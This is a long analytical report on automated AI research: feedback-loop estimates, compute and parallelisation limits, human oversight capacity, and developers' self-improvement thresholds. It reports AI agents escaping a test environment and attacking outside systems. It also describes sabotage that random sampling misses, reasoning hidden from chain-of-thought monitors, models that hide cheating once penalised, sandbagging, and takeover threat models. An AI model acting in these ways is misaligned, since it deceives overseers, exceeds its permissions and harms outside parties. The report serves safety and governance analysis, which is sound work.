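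The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. If AI had since made staff 4 times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026, the gain would be about 9% per point. On these figures, the feedback loop is about 60% as strong as it needs to be for a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for this, though they seem to be getting stronger.

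Two of the coauthors call this calculation "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Research effort also includes compute, so it should rise by less than staff productivity. Both problems suggest the loop is weaker than 60%.

But the threshold could also be lower than 15%. If r were 1.5 instead of 1, the threshold would be about 10%, barely above the estimated gain of 9%. That estimate is an average over more than a year, so later gains could have been larger than earlier ones. If the first eight points had made staff 1.3 times as productive and the next eight had made them another 3.1 times as productive, the total would still be fourfold, but the later gains would be about 15% per point. AI's usefulness has probably grown in roughly this way, since early coding agents often needed so much correction that they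 saved little time.

Ramez Naam is much more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), estimating that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger. Much of his disagreement with Cunningham and colleagues could come from different views of how much AI helps. If Greenblatt's spring guess of 1.55x replaced the fourfold gain in their calculation, each point would add less than 3%, and the loop would need to be more than five times as strong. METR's later review of Anthropic suggests that AI was helping considerably more than that by October. Naam's range could still be right if r is low. Better data from the companies on how they divide their research spending would help settle the question.

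### Whether experiments can stay small

Ege Erdil's objection that testing ideas takes computing power also applies to the feedback loop. In an Epoch AI post quoted in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, he and Matthew Barnett argue that if experiments and ideas complement each other, software can drive acceleration only until compute becomes the bottleneck. They also admit that nobody has a good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other.

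Ho and Whitfill assume that compute makes up about two thirds of research effort and labour one third. If a laboratory fully automates its labour but has a fixed number of chips, φ is then only one third. An r of 1.2 to 1.9 gives an r × φ of about 0.4 to 0.6, so progress fades even with labour fully automated.

Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a laboratory can train the same small model with half as much, it can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Eth and Davidson expect such efficiency gains to ease the computing shortage, and in principle these gains could keep the feedback loop going.

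Software progress can feed on itself only if experiments can stay small. Suppose a test is informative only when it uses at least 1% of the computing power of the next big training run. Then the computing power for one run allows at most a hundred tests, even if better software makes the run itself more effective. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Nobody knows whether they must. Researchers already predict the results of large runs from very small ones, but some methods that fail at small scale work at large scale.

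Cunningham and colleagues describe an even stricter limit, in which new algorithms help only when a laboratory has enough training compute to use them. With a fixed supply of chips, capabilities would then stop improving, even if AI kept finding better algorithms.

The maximum speed is also uncertain, because it is sensitive to small changes in the elasticity, which nobody has measured well. At the elasticity of 0.7 used earlier, the maximum was about 5 times today's pace. In one version of the model that Davidson discusses, with an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast as today. Even with that limit, a year of software progress at today's pace would take less than two weeks.

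### Waiting for results

Adding researchers doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies imagined that their company had replaced each employee with 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in research labour would make AI progress between 2 and 20 times as fast, and most thought the main limit would be how long experiments take to run.

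In the simple formula for labour and compute, this range implies a labour exponent of 0.1 to 0.44. That is lower than the 0.55 in Greenblatt's model, so these researchers seem to expect less from extra labour than he does. One said that experiments were already queuing for machines. The researchers also gave examples of methods that small tests might miss, such as training a model on human feedback, which works well for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

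The same researchers suggested many ways to get more out of limited compute. Besides catching bugs, AI could stop unpromising experiments early, check that each test would answer the team's question, and put more work into prompts and fine-tuning, which need relatively little compute. One researcher proposed having large groups of AI workers solve hard problems together, then training the next model on their answers. The researchers disagreed widely about how much these improvements would add. The range of 2 to 20 is little more than an informed guess, since it comes from only five people interviewed in March 2024. It also describes the effect of a given amount of extra labour, so it doesn't settle whether r is above 1.

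Large training runs also cause delays, since they can take three months or more. If every generation needs a new run of that length, generations can't arrive much faster than four a year, although each could be a bigger improvement than the last. Better training methods could shorten the runs, but a laboratory has to choose between training an equally good model sooner and training a better one in the same time. It could also repeatedly improve an existing model without starting again, though Chan and colleagues don't know how far this can go.

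### A million researchers at once

Adding researchers helps only if they have different useful things to do. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try one improvement before they know what to try next. Standard models of AI research leave out this constraint, so in them enough extra researchers can produce any amount of progress immediately.

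Trammell adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which rises as laboratories develop better tools for dividing and combining work. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual prediction of an explosion still holds. If it rises more slowly, but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises more slowly still, automation may permanently increase the speed of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

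AI systems that do research may be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything the others know, so it needs no onboarding, and copies can easily share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers a laboratory can use. However, copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

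Nathan Lambert makes a similar argument about today's agents in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He thinks that the more agents a company assigns to a problem, the more they waste effort and repeat each other, so he expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. Training a more varied set of agents could reduce the repetition, but that would itself take research.

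These disagreements can be tested. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when adding agents stops helping. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. Small versions of both experiments look affordable, but only a few companies could test whether the results hold at the scale of a frontier training run.

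### What would stop a loop

A limit can stop a runaway loop if it gets tighter as fast as AI improves. An r below 1 would do this, because each improvement would need more additional effort than the last one supplied. The same would happen if experiments had to grow with the frontier while the number of chips stayed fixed, or if the ceiling on useful researchers rose too slowly. A human task that AI can't take over would also stop a partial loop if nothing else can replace it. Progress could still be fast under any of these limits. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, and laboratories could keep improving their models as they bought more chips.

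Long training runs are more likely to delay a feedback loop than to stop it, since a three-month wait doesn't get longer as models improve. Missing research skills would also only delay it if AI eventually learns them. Over a longer period, the chip shortage may also prove to be only a delay, because more capable models bring in revenue that pays for more computing power. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough could cause an explosion even though some tasks remain hard to automate. But building factories and power stations takes years, so a loop that needs more hardware would be slower than one that needs only better software.

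A shortage of data might affect some subjects much more than others. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress after 2028. Models can keep learning without more of it in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check their attempts. In biology, they may have to wait for laboratory results. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a feedback loop is more likely to begin with skills that are easy to check, including much of AI research, and it could run for some time before other abilities caught up.

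Two of their coauthors, writing for METR, don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

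## Does the need for human researchers make AI development safer?

Even if AI progress never runs away by itself, it matters whether the people still involved in AI research make it safer. The argument that they do goes roughly like this:

1. People who choose research directions and approve results can notice when something is wrong and stop it.
2. People work slowly, so as long as research depends on them, there is time to test new models and pass laws.
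3. Dangerous failures will show up while AI systems are still too weak to do much damage.

If these premises hold, AI research should stay reasonably safe for as long as it needs people. Each premise is partly true, but was more convincing when AI did less of the work.

### Weak and strong recursion

The argument's clearest recent basis is Dean Ball's distinction in Hyperdimensional between weak and strong recursion. Ball works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity. In *weak recursion*, a technology is an important input for making more and better versions of itself, as when railways carried the equipment and materials for laying more railways. In *strong recursion*, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball says this has never happened, as far as anyone knows. Even humans don't do it, because each generation teaches the next but doesn't design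 its brains.

Ball thinks METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is good evidence of weak recursion, but he sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. Public information supports him so far. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the think tank RAND, reports that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. OpenAI also says that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

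Ball thinks that weak recursion, even with people still in charge, could bring faster gains in AI capabilities over the next year or so than anyone has seen, and significantly raise the risks in areas such as cryptography and chemical design. He wants to rule out AI companies handing control of AI development to AI. He writes that people should stay in control "not just in name but in actual fact", and he supports laws to enforce this worldwide.

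That condition is hard to check from the outside, because a company whose staff approve every experiment without understanding any of them would still look like a case of weak recursion.

### More work than anyone can read

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates how much AI work people would have to supervise. Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI researchers, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, or almost a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people who spent their whole working week reading at 250 words a minute would get through about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that output. If the number of AI researchers grew as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, about 3.3-fold a year, the share those people could read would fall to around one millionth after four years.

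These figures are rough, and they hold only if the company has enough chips to keep all 10,000 agents busy. But even if the true output were a hundred times smaller, a thousand full-time readers would see only about 1% of it.

A better objection is that people can check a random sample instead of reading everything. Sampling works well for common mistakes but badly for rare, deliberate ones. If one experiment in a hundred has the same flaw, a person who carefully checks 300 random experiments has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But if an AI system has sabotaged one experiment in a million, that person has only a 0.03% chance of finding the sabotage.

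To catch rare problems, companies would need other AI systems to read everything and pass on what looks suspicious. One promising method is to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. But models don't always write down what influences them. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview that Lermen cites, the model's written reasoning mentioned only about 1% of the time that it might be in a test. Tools that examine its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29% of transcripts. Some of those signs may have been false alarms, but the difference is large. Researchers are also developing models that do some of their reasoning in numbers instead of words, and an AI researcher might adopt this method for efficiency.

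People also tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right. Lermen points to research on other kinds of automation, in which people double-check less after the first few results turn out fine. Human review also became less common at the customer-support company that He and colleagues studied, as its developers wrote more code with AI.

AI could also make supervision easier. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems leave detailed logs of their work, and that companies can monitor them continuously, which human staff would never accept. When AI writes the code, researchers also have more time to check it, though they could use that time to make the next model more capable instead.

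So far, people's record of noticing problems is mixed at best. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* describes an incident in which more than 1,200 AI agents escaped from a developer's test environment, coordinated on a makeshift message board and attacked outside systems to pass a test. The developer was OpenAI, and the main target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of the agents alerted a researcher. People had designed the test and could have stopped it at any time, but OpenAI didn't detect the attack until one of the targets began tracking it.

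A person could also misuse the access that research agents have. Sarma and colleagues warn that agents working inside a laboratory can reach its most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised an agent could subtly influence future AI systems. The attack wouldn't require an agent capable of running a research programme.

### When six months is a year

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which matters for the second premise. At that pace, the models improve as much during a six-month safety review as they used to in a year, and as much during the two years a law might take to pass as they used to in four. Reviewers and legislators would have to finish in half the time for the models to improve no more in the meantime than they did before.

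More frequent models would make the problem worse. In February, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that new models came every six to nine months before reasoning models arrived, and every three to four months afterward. In his most cautious scenario for automated research, he suggested that noticeably better models would come every one to two months. At that rate, a company could finish three to six new models during a six-month review of one.

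Testers were already struggling before METR reported the acceleration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to find a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that gave any user access to its cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version. Slow progress may leave time for a second test, but someone still has to make sure it happens.

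Research can also move quickly while people remain essential. Participants in the Georgetown workshop that Toner and colleagues describe had several different pictures of how automation might develop:

- AI takes over more and more of the work, and each improvement speeds up the next until people have almost no part in it.
- AI takes over much of the work, but the improvements run out and capabilities level off early.
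- The tasks that AI can't do hold everything to a manageable pace, and people stay closely involved.
- People keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do, and progress may be very fast anyway.

The argument that needing human researchers makes AI development safer assumes something like the third picture. But in the fourth, which Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie", people are just as necessary, and regulators could still fall far behind.

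### Dangers that arrive earlier

A model doesn't have to be good at AI research to be dangerous. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs a model that can find weaknesses in software, but the model doesn't need to be able to choose a good research question. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI is already superhuman at many aspects of cybersecurity and that its abilities there double every five months.

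Biology raises a similar worry. In his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, the economist Noah Smith notes that AI can already design viruses that don't exist in nature. He thinks there is a substantial chance that AI-designed viruses will kill most people within the next decade or two, whether a person or a rogue AI agent releases them. That is a personal judgement, and designing a virus is much easier than making one that spreads and kills as intended. But the danger he describes doesn't depend on full automation of AI research, and partial automation could bring it closer by speeding up AI progress.

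Developers can't easily separate these abilities from useful ones, because finding a weakness takes the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. Lermen cites an experiment in which researchers trained open models on chemistry answers from frontier models with safeguards. The open models also picked up dangerous chemistry abilities.

Ball replies that each of these risks has a useful side. Better synthetic biology could transform medicine, and the software weaknesses that AI finds were there all along. That is true, but a lot depends on whether the helpful or the harmful use comes first. If defenders get a new model a few months before attackers, they can fix many of the weaknesses it finds. Faster progress may shorten that head start.

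Ball's argument is also not enough to support the third premise, that failures will appear early enough for people to learn from them. The best example for the premise is the Hugging Face attack, which revealed a serious problem and got a great deal of attention without causing a catastrophe. Christiano (2026) finds the attack much less comforting in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Christiano, an AI researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself, thinks the attack developed in almost the same way as an attempted AI takeover would, and that the main things missing were the ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles.

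Early failures help only if developers can fix them. According to Christiano, when developers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A developer who sees the cheating disappear from tests can't tell whether the model has stopped or become better at hiding it. If the model is hiding it, responding to the early warning has made the problem harder to see, and the next model may be capable enough to do more damage by cheating.

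Relying on AI's current weaknesses to last would also be unwise, since Claude came to lead a much larger share of Anthropic's research in just six months. AI may take longer to get good at choosing research directions, but there are some early signs of progress. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. Predicting which idea will do better is much easier than coming up with a good one, but it is part of what people mean by research taste.

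Toner and colleagues think evidence that AI can handle ideas and strategy might not appear until shortly before full automation, which would leave little warning. If a company's safety depends on AI lacking an ability, it needs another safeguard ready before a model acquires that ability, and the company may not know in advance which model that will be.

Some sceptics expect the need for people to last much longer. Salvaggio attributes many recent gains to reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He argues that success at these tasks doesn't imply progress on the other tasks that self-improvement would require. If he is right, people could remain essential to AI research for years. But his argument gives little reason to worry less about cybersecurity, because a computer can usually check whether an attack has worked.

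### Whether safety research speeds up too

Faster AI research would be less worrying if safety work sped up as well. Ball says every frontier company's safety strategy depends on increasingly capable AI to watch other agents for misbehaviour, improve security and help with research. This research includes alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside them. He thinks this work might become impossible without AI's help.

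Lermen expects AI to speed up capability research much more than alignment research. He argues that automatic scores make it easy to train models on code and mathematics, but companies have no comparable score for honesty or willingness to accept correction. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. Some alignment questions are also partly philosophical, such as what an AI system should do when two people it answers to give it conflicting instructions.

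If alignment research lags behind, as Lermen expects, oversight of automated researchers could suffer too. People can't read everything these researchers produce, so they need an AI overseer they can trust, and building one is a goal of alignment research.

He overstates the contrast a little. He says a model can't fake high performance on a capability test, but Christiano gives examples of models that cheat, getting high scores in ways their developers didn't want. Capability researchers also have to worry about misleading scores, though they usually find out sooner because a model that can't really write code will disappoint its users.

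Safety research can speed up and still finish too late, even though it doesn't have to speed up as much as capability research to be ready in time. Suppose a dangerous ability is three years away and a safeguard against it needs two more years of research. The safeguard would be ready a year early. If AI makes capability research twice as fast and safety research 1.25 times as fast, the ability arrives after 18 months and the safeguard after about 19. In this example, safety research would have to become at least 1.33 times as fast for the safeguard to be ready in time.

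Anthropic has already tried automating some alignment research. In the project mentioned earlier, in which agents beat human experts, the agents proposed and tested ideas for training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Lermen himself cites this work, which is a counterexample to any claim that AI can't do alignment research.

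It also fits his argument quite well. The agents could make progress because people had turned the problem into a task with a score. In an experiment like this, researchers can hide the correct answers from the strong model and use them afterwards to see how well it learned. Nobody will have those answers when the strong model really does know more than its supervisors. A method that scores well in the experiment might still fail then, or produce a model that has learned to tell its supervisors what they expect to hear.

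Plenty of other safety work is ordinary engineering, such as building tests, searching logs for odd behaviour and running interpretability experiments. Agents should be able to help a lot with this, so safety teams can work faster too. Lermen is probably right that capability research gains more from automation, but how much more is unknown.

Companies could find out with fairly little effort whether AI helps safety research as much as capability research. Chan and colleagues suggest asking staff on both kinds of team the same questions about how much AI helps them, and comparing how models score on both kinds of research task. METR's trial with programmers showed that staff surveys can be badly wrong about the size of a gain. Surveys may be more reliable for comparing two teams, as long as both teams are wrong in similar ways.

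### Checking whether oversight keeps up

Chan and colleagues' main concern is what they call the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight AI R&D needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap from both sides. It produces more work to check and can leave fewer people who understand it. To track this and other effects of automation, they propose 14 measures, and recommend these five for companies that want to know how automation affects oversight:

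| Measure | What the company would record | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How AI influences research priorities, training runs and releases | Among the easiest |
| Researchers' time | How many hours people spend on oversight and on other work | Among the easiest |
| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take with and without human approval | Among the easiest |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI tries to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour, and how seriously | Somewhat harder |
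| Reviews of past work | How often AI's work turns out to have defects, at each level of oversight | Hardest |

The measures are more useful together. If AI's influence on major decisions grows while its work contains more defects, the company has a problem it would miss by looking at either measure alone. If staff approve ten times as many experiments as last year but spend no more time reviewing them, their approval probably means less than it did.

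Another of the 14 directly tests whether people and their tools would notice sabotage. A company tells an AI system to sabotage research in a realistic copy of the company's own systems, then counts how often its oversight catches the attempt. If the oversight misses half the attempts, the first premise of the reassuring argument is doubtful at that company, though the test wouldn't show whether a model would try sabotage without being told to. Companies may not want to publish such results, so Chan and colleagues suggest sharing the sensitive ones only with auditors or government.

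Participants in the Georgetown workshop agreed that better data would be valuable but doubted it would settle their disagreements about how far automation will go. They shared the two concerns about less understanding and less time to respond, but differed widely on how the extreme scenarios rank among AI's risks. Researchers elsewhere seem more worried on average. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 AI researchers. According to Lermen, 20 of them put the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks.

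The workshop's participants also disagreed about what automated AI research would mean for the rest of the world. Some thought it obvious that an AI system good enough to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected it to need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, before it could do much in manufacturing or medicine. If the second group is right, the largest effects outside AI companies would come some time after the companies automated their research, and governments could use that time to respond. The delay would give less protection against cyberattacks, since AI companies already train their models to write and test software.

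Even with good data, there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2026), an American nonprofit. IST made this point when announcing its programme on recursive self-improvement, which started in August with an initial grant of $875,000 and the support of the Future of Life Institute. The Future of Life Institute isn't neutral on the subject, as its president, Anthony Aguirre, calls building AI that improves itself "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*.

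*Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the programme's director, Krystal Jackson, starts from how companies use AI. It covers how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. This approach is sensible because the same model can pose very different risks in different set-ups. A model that suggests code to an engineer needs less supervision than one that can change the training data, start a training run and decide whether the result is good enough.

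### Whether to slow down

People who are reassured by the need for human researchers tend to want oversight, but not limits on the use of AI in research. Ball would require the largest companies to have outside evaluators embedded in their development teams, disclose worrying incidents, maintain strong security and undergo safety audits. But he opposes a ban on using AI to build better AI. He thinks a ban would sacrifice too much medical progress, economic growth and ability to compete with other countries, and would take away tools that safety researchers need.

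People who think partial automation is already dangerous want the option to slow AI development, and some want to slow it now. The best-known call came in September 2026 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment.

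Amodei and Ball agree about evaluators. They disagree more about the pace of AI development, which is also where a company acting alone can do the least. If Anthropic slowed down while its competitors didn't, it would lose its lead, and the world might get the same capabilities a little later from a less careful company.

Many of the people who do the work share Amodei's concern. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, report that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies in the US signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not demand an immediate slowdown.

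OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, takes a similar position, according to *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026). He thinks AI development should go only as fast as confidence in its safety allows, which would mean strengthening safeguards while work continues and coordinating a slowdown when necessary. But a company under competitive pressure may feel confident too soon. Pachocki says voluntary commitments may eventually have to become mandatory standards, which could involve outside auditors or governments.

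Christiano goes further and thinks the industry should probably slow down now, until it has the security and governance to slow down much more sharply when it matters most. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies instead build AI as fast and easily as they can. Few of the steps behind that estimate can be checked, but his case for acting early would hold even if the chance were much lower, because companies and governments that have never coordinated a small slowdown are unlikely to manage a large one in a crisis.

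Fist and colleagues are less sure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks. Badly designed rules could give a few companies too much power, put the most careful companies at a disadvantage or delay useful products unrelated to the danger. They would prefer to set thresholds for when automated research becomes seriously risky. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

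This would have smaller downsides than a general slowdown, and it doesn't require anyone to decide today whether the pace is already too fast. But governments would need to be able to tell when a company has crossed a threshold. Sarma and colleagues found that frontier laboratories don't systematically report how much of their research is done by AI, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many of their improvements come from AI's ideas.

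## Where do developers draw the line for automated AI research?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set a threshold for automated AI research beyond which they must take further safety measures. Anthropic bases its threshold on how fast AI is improving. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also consider what a model can do, so the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's.

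### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety commitments. The October 2024 version had two levels for AI R&D. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely, and the higher level if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

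Anthropic measured that progress in effective compute, which it estimated had grown about 35-fold a year for the world's most capable model. Two years of growth in a single year would therefore be an increase of 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold.

Anthropic has since dropped the entry-level test and now draws the line at the doubling. The change matters most for AI that helps people without replacing them. A model that made every researcher much faster but couldn't finish a project alone would not have met the old test, but it could cross the new line. A model that could do everything a junior researcher does might not cross it, if junior work wasn't what limited the company's progress.

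AI also has to cause the acceleration. Suppose a laboratory's models used to improve by 10 points a year and now improve by 20, but half of the increase comes from extra chips and half from AI. The pace has doubled, but AI alone would have raised it only to 15, so on a strict reading the laboratory hasn't reached the line. Someone therefore has to estimate how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

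Anthropic's baseline of 2018 to 2024 is also a problem. The company released its first Claude model in 2023, so it had no models of its own to compare with for most of that period. METR found that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, but it used a baseline that starts in March 2024, about when Anthropic's baseline ends. If AI was already improving faster in 2024 and 2025 than in the years before, a company could reach Anthropic's line without doubling its recent pace.

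### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level. A model at the High level makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

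OpenAI used to include self-improvement in a broader category called Model Autonomy, which also covered the ability to act alone for long periods and to survive and spread without human help. In April 2025, it made self-improvement a separate category because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and might do irreversible harm.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it helps the company as much as giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would, compared with how they worked in 2024. The threshold measures uplift, so people can still be doing much of the work. Reaching it may not speed up AI progress much. If one extra engineer per researcher doubled OpenAI's research labour, AI progress would be about 1.3 times as fast under Greenblatt's model.

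OpenAI defines its Critical threshold as full automation of AI R&D, and gives two signs of it. The early sign is an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist. The late sign is that the model causes a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), and sustains that pace for several months.

At High, OpenAI's only specific requirement for self-improvement is stronger security, such as protection against theft of the model. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misuse and against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use. OpenAI treats High self-improvement as an early milestone. By then, it should have made good progress on the larger investments it will need at Critical. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security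 controls.

These definitions may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first outlined there, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The April 2025 wording still seems to be in force, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, links to that update, and OpenAI used the same categories and levels when it rated new models in November.

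### Google DeepMind's two levels

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for the pace of AI progress and one for what a model can do. The company reaches the first when people have used AI to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. A model reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost as the team.

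The second level is much more demanding than Anthropic's old test, because it covers Google's best teams as well as its junior staff. The first level is vague because Google DeepMind doesn't say which years count as history or how much faster is "substantially" faster. Two careful people with the same data could therefore disagree about whether the company has crossed it.

| Line | What the developer measures | Baseline | Can partial automation trigger it? | What the developer must do |
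|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earlier | Ability to do all of an entry-level researcher's work | None | Only if AI does that whole job | Show that it has reduced the risks from misaligned models |
| Anthropic, current | Pace of progress, with AI as the cause | 2018–2024 | Yes | Apply stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI, High | How much the model helps researchers | 2024 | Yes | Tighten security |
| OpenAI, Critical (early sign) | Ability to outdo human research scientists | None | No | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
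| OpenAI, Critical (late sign) | Pace of model generations | 2024 | In principle, if progress is five times as fast | The same |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace of progress | "Historical" rates | Yes | Protect model weights more strongly and review safety before wide use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability to replace any team that improves AI | None | No | The same, with stronger protection of weights |

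### Testing early or measuring late

A company can test a model's ability before its researchers start using it. If the model passes, the company still has time to tighten security or restrict the model's access. But a test of independent research would miss most of the benefit people get from working with the model.

Measuring the laboratory's pace catches the benefit wherever it comes from, but it takes time, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. Suppose OpenAI starts producing a new generation of models every four weeks instead of every twenty, and waits three months to be sure the pace will last. By then its models will have improved as much as in 15 months at the 2024 rate.

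A developer can shorten this delay by forecasting. In 2024 Anthropic counted a projected doubling as well as an observed one. A forecast can trigger safeguards in time, but it depends on judgement, and a company that doesn't want to cross the line can find reasons to expect a slowdown.

Pace also depends on decisions unrelated to the models' capabilities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company pausing internal training and holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its safety standards. Pauses like these lengthen the gap between generations, so the company looks further from a line based on pace. But its existing models are still just as good at research, and progress could speed up again as soon as the pause ends.

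Ability tests can underestimate a model if it recognises them and does worse on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's framework requires either a test method that overcomes sandbagging or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. This is sensible, but an upper estimate is hard to set when nobody has seen the model's best work.

Measuring both ability and pace, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do, is better than relying on one. But if the ability level is very high and the pace level comes late, a laboratory could go through a long period of fast, AI-assisted progress before reaching either. OpenAI's High level falls within that period, which makes it more useful than its modest requirements suggest.

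### Why Astra is High and Sol isn't

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. OpenAI rated Astra High for self-improvement and Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical abilities.

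OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models had reached High for self-improvement as of July. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first High model it has released externally, so an unreleased model may have reached that level earlier.

OpenAI declared its automated research intern finished more than two months before it rated any released model High. The two decisions can be consistent, because the High rating is based on a mid-career engineer, who is more capable than an intern. But OpenAI's researchers were already getting a lot of help from AI by then.

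OpenAI used these five tests, as thezvi reports from the system card:

- *Internal Research Debugging* gives the model the code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and asks what went wrong.
- *KernelGen 1P* asks it to write a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version, with the same output.
- *NanoGPT* measures how far it can cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy.
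- *PostTrainBench Lite* gives it a fixed amount of time and compute to improve an already trained model at a particular task.
- *MLE-Bench Revised* has it train a model on data from a competition, then compares the predictions with reference solutions.

All five tasks are well specified, and debugging comes closest to what a good assistant engineer does all day. The High level is about how much the model helps people, but none of the tasks has a person work with the model, so OpenAI has to infer that help from what the model can do by itself. thezvi thinks the tests don't give a great picture on their own, but are good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model.

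A trial with people would be more direct. OpenAI could give teams different models for similar projects, and reviewers could judge the results without knowing which model each team used. This would be slow, and teams might resent losing the better model, but even a small trial would help show whether the five tests predict useful research.
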